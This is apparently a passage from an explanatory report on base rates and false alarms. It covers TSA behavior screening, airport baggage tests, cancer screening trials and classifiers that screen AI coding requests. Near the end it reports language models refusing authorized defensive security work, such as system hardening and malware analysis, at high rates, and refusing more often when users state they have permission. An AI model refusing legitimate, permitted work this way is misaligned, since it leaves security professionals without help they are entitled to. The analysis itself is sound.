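The points system was needed because single signs are common. Larry Willis told Congress that about 8% of randomly chosen travelers showed at least one of the listed signs (*Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*, 2011). About 1.2 million people flew within the United States each day, so referring everyone with at least one sign would have meant nearly 100,000 daily searches.

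### Referrals, arrests and terrorists

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) counted what happened to passengers during SPOT's first four years, and the 2013 report did the same for two later years at 49 airports:

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Boardings | About 2 billion | Not given |
| Referrals to secondary screening | 151,943 | About 61,000 |
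| Referrals to police | 14,104 | About 8,700 |
| Arrests | 1,083 | 365 |
| Share of secondary referrals ending in arrest | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Terrorists found | None known | None known |

Of the 1,083 arrests in the first period, 427 were for being in the country illegally, 209 for outstanding warrants, 166 for forged documents and 125 for suspected drugs. The Intercept (2015) obtained SPOT records in which nearly 90% of the arrests were for immigration violations. People involved in the program were not surprised, because its designers had partly modeled the checklist on programs for catching smugglers and people crossing the border illegally.

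The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look. Officials said 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to be investigated for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely if ever learned the results. If police had recognized every terrorist among the roughly 213,000 people referred, finding none would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 71,000 of them was a terrorist.

GAO also provides some evidence on misses. It traced 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots and found that they had passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times, but it could not confirm that behavior officers were on duty at those checkpoints. Some of the 16 were on their way to join or train with terrorists abroad, so they may have had little to fear from a search.

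### Nine times better than chance

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had a contractor compare SPOT with random selection. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports put 71,589 randomly selected passengers through the referral process. The comparison group was 23,265 passengers whom officers at the same airports had referred for their behavior. Willis, who managed the research, reported that SPOT was nine times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" traveler, meaning someone who had forged documents or a seriously prohibited or illegal item, or whom the police arrested. GAO reported that SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely, depending on which of these outcomes was counted.

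A ninefold improvement sounds impressive, but it is a ratio of two precisions. Random selection has a precision equal to the prevalence, so SPOT's precision is the prevalence multiplied by the factor. The table below applies factors of 9 and 52 to the prevalences that the study estimated, and to one assumed rate for actual attackers:

| What the officers hope to find | Prevalence | Precision at 9 times chance | Precision at 52 times chance |
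|---|---|---|---|
| Any high-risk outcome | 1 in 750 | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Forged documents | 1 in 2,000 | 0.45% | 2.6% |
| Grounds for arrest | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.52% |
| An attacker (assumed) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1.9 million |

The factor of 52 probably refers to arrests, because it gives a precision close to the 0.6% of referrals that ended in arrest in 2011 and 2012. If so, it rests on only about seven arrests in the random group, assuming a rate of 1 in 10,000, so chance alone could have halved or doubled it.

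When nearly all flags are false, a screen beats chance by a factor almost equal to its likelihood ratio. SPOT's ratio is about 9, far below the 800 assumed for the classifier in the example month.

SPOT's recall must also have been tiny, since officers referred so few people. In the first period they referred about one boarding passenger in 13,000. Choosing that many people at random would catch one high-risk traveler in 13,000. A method nine times better would catch about one in 1,500, and a method 52 times better would catch one in 250. (These figures combine a referral rate and a comparison from different years, so they are rough.)

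The study did not measure the factor for terrorists, so nobody knows what it would be. A person with an outstanding warrant has an obvious reason to be nervous near police, while a terrorist may be calmer or may have practiced. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed behavior detection in 2008 and objected to treating success with drug smugglers and wanted people as success with terrorists.

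### Problems with the comparison

Even the ninefold figure may be wrong. Officers knew which passengers had been randomly selected and may have searched them less carefully. Also, 61% of the random passengers but only 33% of the SPOT passengers came from July to September 2010, when travelers may have differed from those in the rest of the year.

GAO found a more serious flaw in the results for arrests. Passengers referred by SPOT started secondary screening with enough points to have passed the first threshold, while random passengers started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so a SPOT passenger needed fewer additional points. An arrest required a call to the police, so the design itself would have produced more arrests in the SPOT group.

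Another mistake probably biased the comparison against SPOT. Officials at some airports left certain kinds of passengers out of the random group because searching them seemed unreasonable. If those passengers were unusually harmless, leaving them out made random selection look better than it was. Some officers also ignored the selection procedure. At one airport, they called out numbers that felt random to them, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check for such problems, nine of them in the last two months.

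The department considered these limitations minor. It also accused GAO of introducing errors when it reanalyzed a related study of SPOT's indicators. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's method, and that its own extension linked 18 of the 41 indicators to high-risk outcomes, compared with the contractor's 14. GAO objected to the underlying records, which came from a database that let officers enter at most eight behaviors per passenger. SPOT may well have beaten random selection at finding forged documents, but the comparison can't establish by how much.

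### The science behind the indicators

Research on lying gave little reason to expect better. GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people who judged from behavior whether someone was lying were right about 54% of the time, slightly better than chance. One of the reviews found that trained people, such as police officers, did no better than untrained ones. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact had only weak links to deception, and in experiments people tended to move their hands and feet less when they lied, contrary to popular belief.

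A small study of a similar program in another country suggests how a behavioral screen can seem to work. Security officials questioned passengers selected for their behavior more often than passengers selected at random. When the researchers instead compared the passengers selected for their behavior with others who shared their physical characteristics, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the original result came more from profiling than from observing behavior.

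The officers didn't apply the indicators consistently. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the behaviors differently. Across 2,199 officers, referrals ranged from none to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals for two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO measured, though some of the differences between airports may reflect real differences between passengers.

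SPOT had cost about $900 million by 2012, and GAO recommended limiting its funding until TSA had better evidence. TSA responded by cutting the budget and shortening the list of indicators to 36. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list and found that only three gave valid support to the indicators they were cited for. Those three covered eight indicators, leaving 28 with no valid evidence. Most of the other sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites.

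The program still had about 2,400 officers at that point and cost $186 million, according to BuzzFeed. TSA moved these officers into its ordinary screening workforce. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also ended Quiet Skies, a program in which air marshals followed selected travelers and recorded their behavior. The department said Quiet Skies had cost about $200 million a year without stopping an attack.

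### Covert tests and missed objects

GAO reported later in 2017 that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoint and baggage screening, but none for behavior detection. Part of the reason is that screening for objects is easier to test. An undercover tester can carry a real prohibited item through a checkpoint, and the share of items that officers find directly measures recall. To test behavior detection, the tester would have to pretend to be planning to blow up a plane, and an actor's nervousness may look nothing like a terrorist's.

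Airport screeners have sometimes done terribly at finding prohibited objects. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had gotten prohibited items past TSA officers in 67 of 70 tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this miss rate of about 95% as an upper figure for baggage screeners. With only 70 tests, true recall could have been from about 1% to 12%. Recall might have been higher against ordinary criminals, who know less about checkpoints than government testers do. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, so they don't show how many misses happened at the X-ray screen.

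### Why people miss rare targets

Screeners miss bombs partly because they hardly ever see a real one. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures of cluttered objects for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Some of these misses are slips that people notice immediately. In a later laboratory task, searchers caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

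Professionals also show the effect. Wolfe's team had newly trained TSA officers inspect five sets of X-rayed bags, with many more weapons in the fourth set than in the others. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers found weapons more reliably in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

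The rarity of a particular item seems to matter too. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a smartphone game about baggage screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, but the game included 78 different illegal items, and looking for many items is closer to a screener's job than looking for one kind of tool.

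The Bayes' rule calculations so far hold recall and the false positive rate fixed as prevalence changes, but that assumption fails for human searchers. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually miss a larger share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. In polygraph screening terms, they drift toward a friendlier threshold without anyone choosing it. Software with a fixed threshold doesn't drift this way, but the people who review its flags might.

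### Artificial threats

Most attempts to counter the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and showing them the parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did eliminate the effect, but at an airport this method would flag an item in every bag.

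Making targets more common works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among L-like shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told the students afterward where the target was. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although a burst of frequent targets had increased them in an earlier experiment. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Practice at finding guns may therefore do little to help screeners find an unfamiliar type of bomb.

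Many airports already do something similar, called threat image projection. The X-ray system inserts a stored image of a weapon into the picture of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns immediately after responding whether the threat was artificial. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million of these insertions at a European airport that aimed to put one in 2.9% of bags. If one bag in a million contained a real bomb, screeners there would see 29,000 artificial threats for every real one.

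The insertions also measure recall continuously. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 insertions were enough to give one screener a reasonably reliable score if the images were hard enough. These scores also predicted who would find real items in covert tests. That is encouraging because Riz à Porta and colleagues found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. However, the insertions do not measure false alarms. An AI provider could likewise test its human reviewers by adding known malicious cases to their queue.

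### PreCheck and the people left behind

TSA has also tried to reduce the number of harmless people it screens closely. In 2011 it opened PreCheck to invited frequent flyers and members of existing trusted-traveler programs. Since December 2013, travelers have also been able to apply directly by paying a fee and giving their fingerprints for a background check. Those who pass can usually leave their laptops and liquids in their bags and go through a lighter search. Verified access to AI models likewise vets users in advance so that fewer harmless ones are screened closely.

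Moving harmless people out of the standard lanes raises the prevalence of attackers among those who remain, but often not by much. Suppose that there are 10 attackers among 100 million travelers, and that 40 million travelers have PreCheck:

| Attackers who pass the vetting | Attackers in standard lanes | Prevalence in standard lanes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 6 million | Up 67% |
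| 2 | 8 | 1 in 7.5 million | Up 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 10 million | None |

Even with perfect vetting, nearly all alarms in the standard lanes would still be false. To make attackers ten times as common in those lanes, TSA would have to clear 90% of travelers through vetting without clearing a single attacker. The larger benefit of vetting is that it saves officers time, which they can spend on everyone else.

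The value of that trade depends on how many attackers pass the vetting. Suppose, using invented rates, that standard screening catches 50% of attackers, lighter screening catches 30%, and the time saved by lighter screening lets standard screening catch 60%. PreCheck then catches more attackers overall only if fewer than a third of them pass the vetting. Critics of trusted-traveler programs have good reason to worry about that fraction, because a terrorist group can recruit someone with no criminal record, and a PreCheck member may turn to violence years after the background check. Members can also usually see from the boarding pass which lane to expect, so an attacker who is a member can wait for a trip with lighter screening.

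Vetting can also fail in simpler ways. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that TSA had given PreCheck screening to a notorious felon who had once belonged to a domestic terrorist group. The felon had never applied for PreCheck, but an automated risk assessment had assigned the lighter screening for that trip. An officer recognized the traveler, and a supervisor told the officer to follow the boarding pass.

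For several years TSA also sent some unvetted passengers to PreCheck lanes, in some cases after behavior officers had seen nothing suspicious. SPOT's recall appears to have been so low that the lack of a referral would have lowered the odds that someone was an attacker by less than half a percent. TSA phased out this practice in 2015. In July 2025 it began letting passengers in standard lanes keep their shoes on too, which slightly reduced what an attacker would gain by passing PreCheck vetting.

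## Cancer screening and follow-up tests

Cancer screening has the same base-rate problem as polygraph and airport screening, but doctors have much better ways to follow up an alarm. Mammograms, X-rays of the breasts, raise suspicion of cancer in many healthy women. Further imaging clears most of them. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue, then settles nearly all of the remaining cases.

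### One round of mammography

Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied almost 3 million screening mammograms of 903,495 women in US registries from 2005 to 2018, leaving out each woman's first. About 445,000 of these examinations used tomosynthesis, a newer three-dimensional form of mammography. In 7.6% of them, radiologists called a healthy woman back for more imaging, and in 1.1% they went on to recommend a biopsy she did not need. (Radiologists call a callback a "recall", which has nothing to do with recall in the sense of sensitivity.)

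Ho and colleagues also cite earlier registry data in which 0.53% of screening mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis. With about five cancers found per 1,000 women, one round of screening looks like this:

| Stage | Women | Women with cancer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammogram | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% (prevalence) |
| Callback for more imaging | 81 | 5 | 6% |
| Recommendation for biopsy | 16 | 5 | 31% |
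| Diagnosis after biopsy | 5 | 5 | Close to 100% |

The table leaves out cancers that the mammogram misses. Of the 76 healthy women whom radiologists call back, the extra imaging clears about 47. Another 18 have to return for a follow-up six months after the screening mammogram, and 11 are advised to have a biopsy.

Each test raises the prevalence for the next one. Cancer is about 12 times as common among the women called back as among all those screened, and this is why the follow-up imaging works so well. It wrongly recommends a biopsy for 11 of 76 healthy women, or 14%, which is a high false positive rate. If clinics gave it to all 1,000 women and it kept that rate, it would wrongly recommend about 144 biopsies, and only 3% of its recommendations would be correct. (A second-stage check on flagged coding requests relies on the same effect.)

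The two rounds of imaging together have a false positive rate of 1.1%, eleven times the classifier's rate in the example month. But 31% of biopsy recommendations are correct, compared with 7.4% of the classifier's flags, because one in 200 women has cancer, while only one in 10,000 requests is malicious.

### Ten years of screening

Most women go through screening many times. If f is the false positive rate of a single test, a healthy person gets through one test without a false alarm with probability 1 − f. If the results are independent, she gets through n tests with probability (1 − f)^n. Her chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

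1 − (1 − f)^n

Ho and colleagues estimated the real ten-year figures for tomosynthesis. The women in their data had only 3.3 examinations each on average, so the estimates come from a statistical model and not from following every woman for a decade. They can be set beside what the formula gives:

| False alarm | Schedule | Rate per test | Formula | Ho and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
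| Callback | 10 yearly tests | 6.8% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| Callback | 5 two-yearly tests | 8.5% | 35.9% | 35.7% |
| Biopsy recommendation | 10 yearly tests | 0.9% | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Biopsy recommendation | 5 two-yearly tests | 1.3% | 6.3% | 6.6% |

Half of women screened for breast cancer every year can expect at least one false callback in ten years, and about one in nine a biopsy recommendation for something that turns out not to be cancer. Screening every two years instead of every year lowers the chance of a false callback by 14 percentage points. Switching from ordinary digital mammography to tomosynthesis lowers it by only 7 points for women screened every year and 2 points for women screened every two years.

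The formula comes close for callbacks, although it wrongly assumes that all women have the same false positive rate. Breast density makes a large difference. Among women in their forties who have yearly tomosynthesis, the ten-year chance of a false callback is 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones. When rates vary like this, more of the false alarms are repeats for the same women, so fewer women get at least one. If half of women had a rate of 3% and half had 10.6%, the average would still be 6.8%, but the ten-year figure would be 47% instead of 50.5%. The formula also doesn't account for women who leave screening because they die or develop cancer.

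The formula gives too low a figure for biopsies, probably because false alarms become less common in later rounds of screening. A third of the tomosynthesis examinations came from a woman's seventh round or later, so the average rate in the data would be lower than the rate a woman faces in her first few rounds.

A developer's requests are screened as many times in a morning as a patient is screened in a decade of mammograms. In the example month, a benign account sends 1,000 requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. By the formula, 63% of benign users would have at least one false flag in that month, and half would have one within about three weeks. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the share would be 9.5% after a month and 70% after a year.

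These figures assume that false flags fall on users at random, which is much less realistic for coding requests than for mammograms. If all of the month's 99,990 false flags fell on 1,000 people who do security work, each of them would get about 100. The false positive rate per request would still be 0.1%, so people can't tell from that rate alone whether a provider is occasionally interrupting most of its users or making the product useless for a few.

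### AI-supported reading in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. To test whether AI could reduce this work, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in mammograms that scored 8 or more. The trial instructed radiologists to call back the women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false.

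*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
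| Callbacks | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Precision of a callback | 30% | 26% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 76 more cancers detected and only seven more false callbacks, with 44% less reading. Precision improved because screening found more cancers at the same false positive rate. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did.

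Swedish radiologists also had a false positive rate of only 1.5%, about a fifth of the US rate for tomosynthesis, yet standard reading found about five cancers per 1,000 women in both countries. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Swedish women wait 18 months to two years between screenings, which gives more cancers time to become visible, while most of the US examinations were yearly. Still, a difference this large suggests that the threshold for a callback and having a second radiologist read the image matter at least as much as the machine.

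### A blood test for many cancers

Galleri, a test made by the US company GRAIL, checks DNA fragments in the blood for signs of cancer. It detects patterns of methylation (chemical marks on DNA) that many kinds of cancer share. A positive result includes a prediction of where in the body the cancer started.

The NHS-Galleri trial in England took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77, up to three times at yearly intervals. GRAIL tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of them and stored the rest. Nurses told people in the tested group only if a result was positive, and doctors then investigated through the health service's usual urgent pathway. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, reported the results for each round, counting a positive as correct if doctors diagnosed a new cancer within 12 months:

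| Round | Prevalence per test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6% | 37.2% | 0.44% | 58.0% |
| Second | 1.5% | 27.1% | 0.40% | 50.4% |
| Third | 1.5% | 26.7% | 0.50% | 45.8% |
| All three | 1.5% | 30.7% | 0.45% | 52.0% |

With a specificity of about 99.5%, a positive result is therefore right about half the time. The test's likelihood ratio is 69, less than a tenth of the 800 assumed for the classifier in the example month. With the same error rates, precision would be 41% at a prevalence of 1%, 6% at 0.1%, and 0.7% at 0.01%, the prevalence in the example month.

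Galleri reduces the base-rate problem partly by testing for many cancers at once. Even with Galleri's error rates, a test for a single cancer that affects one person in 10,000 would have a precision of 0.7%. Neal and colleagues list low prevalence and the accumulation of false positives among the reasons health services cannot simply add a separate screening program for every cancer. After a positive result from a pooled test, doctors need some indication of where the cancer is, and Galleri's first prediction of the cancer's origin was correct in 87% of the cases it detected.

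Precision fell from 58% to 46% over the three rounds, although prevalence hardly changed. Most of the fall came from lower recall, though the false positive rate was also somewhat higher in the third round. Recall fell because the first round had picked up cancers that had been growing undetected for years, and those that remained were newer or harder to detect. A provider that measures its classifier's recall on the first batch of attackers it catches may likewise overestimate how many later ones it will find.

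Some of the false positives may have been correct but early. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer in the next two rounds, and in 44 of them the cancer was where the test had predicted. At the trial's overall rate, 303 people would have about nine diagnoses in two years. Counting the 44 as correct would raise the first round's precision from 58% to 64%. Even in medicine, then, the measured false positive rate depends on how long researchers follow the participants.

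### Why counting detected cancers misleads

A screening test can find many cancers without helping anyone. One reason is lead time, the time between when screening finds a cancer and when symptoms would have appeared. Suppose that a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70. If screening finds it at 63 but treatment makes no difference, he lives for seven years after diagnosis instead of three. He counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70.

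The other reason is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Suppose that symptoms lead to 100 diagnoses and half of these patients die within five years. If screening adds 50 harmless cancers, five-year survival rises from 50% to 67%, although the same 50 people die. The people with harmless cancers may go through surgery or chemotherapy they didn't need. This harm is easy to miss because biopsies confirm these cancers, so they count as true positives. The patients are also likely to believe that screening saved their lives.

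In NHS-Galleri, an English trial, the tested and control groups differed much more in cancers found by screening than in total cancers diagnosed. GRAIL claims in *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) that the test found four to seven times more cancers in clinical studies than standard care alone. In the English trial, screening of any kind found cancer in 1,173 people in the tested group and 290 in the control group, also a fourfold difference. But according to Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, 3,637 people in the tested group were diagnosed with cancer in total, only 7% more than the 3,400 in the control group. Doctors found most of the corresponding cancers in the control group in other ways before the trial ended.

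The trial's main question was whether testing would reduce the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV, when cancer has usually spread and is harder to cure. The researchers had projected a reduction of about 20% for 12 types of cancer that cause most cancer deaths. They found no reduction, with 706 such diagnoses in the tested group and 688 in the control group. The tested group had 14% fewer stage IV diagnoses, a difference on the edge of what chance could explain, but it had enough extra stage III diagnoses to more than offset this.

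Sasieni and colleagues suggest that the test found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. The pattern over time fits this explanation. The rate of stage III and IV cancers was 19% higher in the tested group in the first round, 5% lower in the second and 12% lower in the third, though each difference could be due to chance. They also think overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the extra early cancers, because in earlier studies survival among people with positive results was in line with population averages, even for early-stage cancers. Both points are plausible, but GRAIL paid for the trial and employs some of the researchers, and the researchers acknowledge that the data cannot yet separate earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis. They plan to compare deaths three and six years after the final visits, but they did not design the trial to be large enough to detect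 a difference.

Experts disagree about what to do in the meantime. An editorial published with the trial gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, *Grail multicancer early detection test*, 2026). In the same week, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 10–0 that the test was safe, 6–4 that it was effective, and 7–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks. They also wanted claims of "early" detection removed, and the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). The editorial and the votes partly addressed different questions, since a test can detect cancer accurately without improving anyone's health.

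The MASAI results need the same caution. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterward. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Measured recall is the share of known cancers that screening found, so the extra detections would have raised it from 74% to 78% even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen. Most of the reported improvement therefore does not depend on the drop in interval cancers.

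Hernström and colleagues have evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, interprets this as a real benefit. That seems more likely than not, but MASAI did not measure deaths. Earlier randomized trials did, and *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* cites them as confirming that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer. Those trials, rather than the number of tumors found, are the main reason to accept so many false callbacks.

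### Limits by age and risk

Screening programs usually exclude people who are unlikely to benefit. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to mammography, and screens those with a moderate inherited risk every year instead of every 18 months to two years. England offers lung cancer screening only to people at high risk.

Younger women have fewer cancers to find and more false alarms. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten-year chance of a false callback with yearly tomosynthesis was 61% for women in their forties and 40% for women in their seventies. Cancer is more common in older people, but they are also more likely to die of something else before a slow-growing cancer causes trouble, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern. An upper age limit on screening therefore has to do with overdiagnosis and little to do with precision.

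Targeting a high-risk group does not always improve precision. Galleri detected cancer in 0.18% of tests on people in their fifties and 0.78% of tests on people in their seventies. But its false positive rate rose almost as much, from 0.18% to 0.76%, so about half of positive results were correct in both groups. Testing the older group was still more efficient, because it took about 130 tests to find one cancer instead of about 560. Focusing screening on security work could likewise find more attackers per request checked without making flags more reliable.

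A different approach is to test people who already have symptoms. In November 2026 the National Health Service announced a trial in which 200 general practices will offer blood tests to patients with vague symptoms, according to Good News For The UK's *NHS launches trial of blood test designed to detect hard-to-diagnose cancers* (2026). Neal and colleagues note that about 6% of people whom doctors in England refer urgently for suspected cancer have it. If Galleri had the same error rates in such a group as in NHS-Galleri, 81% of positive results would be correct, but a negative result would reduce the chance of cancer only from 6% to about 4%. The new trial also aims to reassure patients who do not need urgent investigation, which would require a test with much higher recall than Galleri had in NHS-Galleri.

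### Cancer screening and coding requests

The arithmetic of cancer screening applies directly to a coding classifier. A mediocre test can be useful if an earlier test has raised the prevalence among those tested, and a test with a low error rate can still give most people a wrong result if they take it often enough. AI providers can also choose which requests to screen closely, which is equivalent to choosing a screening interval.

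Screening coding requests can also lead to a form of overdiagnosis. Some people who ask for malware are curious or boastful and would never have attacked anyone, and others would have tried and failed. Flagging their requests as malicious is correct, but blocking them prevents no harm. Other attackers may get the same help from a different model. Counts of blocked requests and banned accounts, like counts of detected tumors, therefore don't measure how much harm screening prevents. A provider would need to measure attacks to show that its classifier prevents them. A randomized trial would be hard to run because the victims are usually not customers and an attacker with several accounts could end up in both groups.

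Cancer screening is easier than screening coding requests in one important respect, because tumors do not adapt to the test. Galleri's recall fell after the first round because that round had already found the cancers that were easiest to detect, not because the remaining cancers had adapted. Radiologists can publish exactly what they look for without making the next mammogram less accurate, but an AI provider that published its criteria would help attackers rewrite their requests to avoid detection. Because attackers adapt, the recall a provider measured last month may already be out of date.

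The larger difference is that cancer screening can be followed by a biopsy, whose result nearly everyone accepts. This makes a high share of false alarms tolerable in both mammography and Galleri. MASAI used pathology reports to determine which callbacks had been correct, and radiologists learn from their mistakes in the same way. Reviewers of flagged coding requests have no comparable test. If penetration testers and attackers ask for the same exploit in the same words, a reviewer could study the requests for a week without learning which came from attackers.

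## What false alarms cost developers and reviewers

A provider has no equivalent of a biopsy to quickly clear every honest user its classifier flags. Developers lose time when a flag interrupts their work, and reviewers lose time reading harmless requests. The example month has 99,990 false flags, an average of one per account. Assuming each one takes ten minutes of a developer's time, developers lose about 16,700 hours that month.

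### Who receives the false flags

The average hides how unevenly the flags may fall. Suppose that 1,000 of the accounts belong to security professionals, and that the classifier flags 5% of their requests but only 0.05% of everyone else's harmless ones. The overall false positive rate is still almost exactly 0.1%:

| Group | Accounts | False positive rate | False flags | Flags per account | Time lost per account |
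|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 1,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 50 | About 8 hours |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 0.05% | About 49,500 | 0.5 | 5 minutes |

The security professionals have 1% of the accounts and receive half of the false flags. Each is interrupted two or three times a day and loses about a working day a month as a result. About 60% of other users see no false flags. If the provider surveyed a random sample of users, most would probably say the filter was no trouble.

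The 5% is invented, but it may be too low for some kinds of security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested language models on 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer networks. The models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning but neutral wording. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means closing off ways to attack a computer, and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. The work was defensive and authorized, so all these refusals were false alarms about intent.

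If a classifier flagged hardening requests at that rate and flagged nothing else, a professional who devoted about one request in nine to hardening would have 5% of their requests flagged. The comparison is loose because the study measured refusals by the models, not flags by a separate classifier. The study also predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whose behavior may differ.

The models refused more often when told that the user had permission for the task. The researchers suggest that models treat such a statement as a sign of an attack. That could be reasonable if attackers claimed permission more often than honest users do, but the study can't test this because it included only defenders.

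### Blocks in the middle of long tasks

One instruction to a coding agent can lead to many calls to the model, so false alarms add up within a single task as they do over years of mammograms. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected averaged about 110 tool calls. If the classifier checks every call and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag during a task is:

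| Share of benign calls flagged | Task with 110 calls | Task with 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 99.6% | Nearly 100% |

False flags probably come in clusters, so they probably affect fewer tasks than this. But tasks are also getting longer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had carried out a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand.

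A single false alarm can affect the rest of a coding session. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a classifier flags a request to a Fable model in Claude Code as cyber-related, the request runs again on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. If a developer leaves an agent working on a task of 1,000 calls and doesn't notice the change, a false positive rate of 0.1% would send an average of 37% of the calls to the older model. For a task of 110 calls, the share would be about 5%.

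OpenAI's safeguards can also affect work that has nothing to do with security. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account, which slows responses. It designed these checks to apply across both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A security professional with 50 false flags a month could therefore have all 1,000 requests delayed. Users can report a mistake, but this does not immediately remove the checks.

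Companies that build products on OpenAI's models face a larger risk, because many people may share one account. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI warns that it may temporarily limit access to a model when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. At the rates above, a company with 1,000 ordinary users would produce about 500 false flags a month, ten times as many as one security professional. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so it can restrict one person without disrupting the others.

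### Documented cases

Public complaints show which kinds of work set off the classifiers, but they are a poor guide to how often false flags occur. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan counted at least ten substantive reports of false flags in Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026, from people doing work such as system administration and routine maintenance of their own code. Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users in March, according to Fortune (2026). At the example month's average of one false flag per account, 1.6 million users would have received about 6.4 million false flags in four months. Either the real rate was far lower or hardly anyone filed a report.

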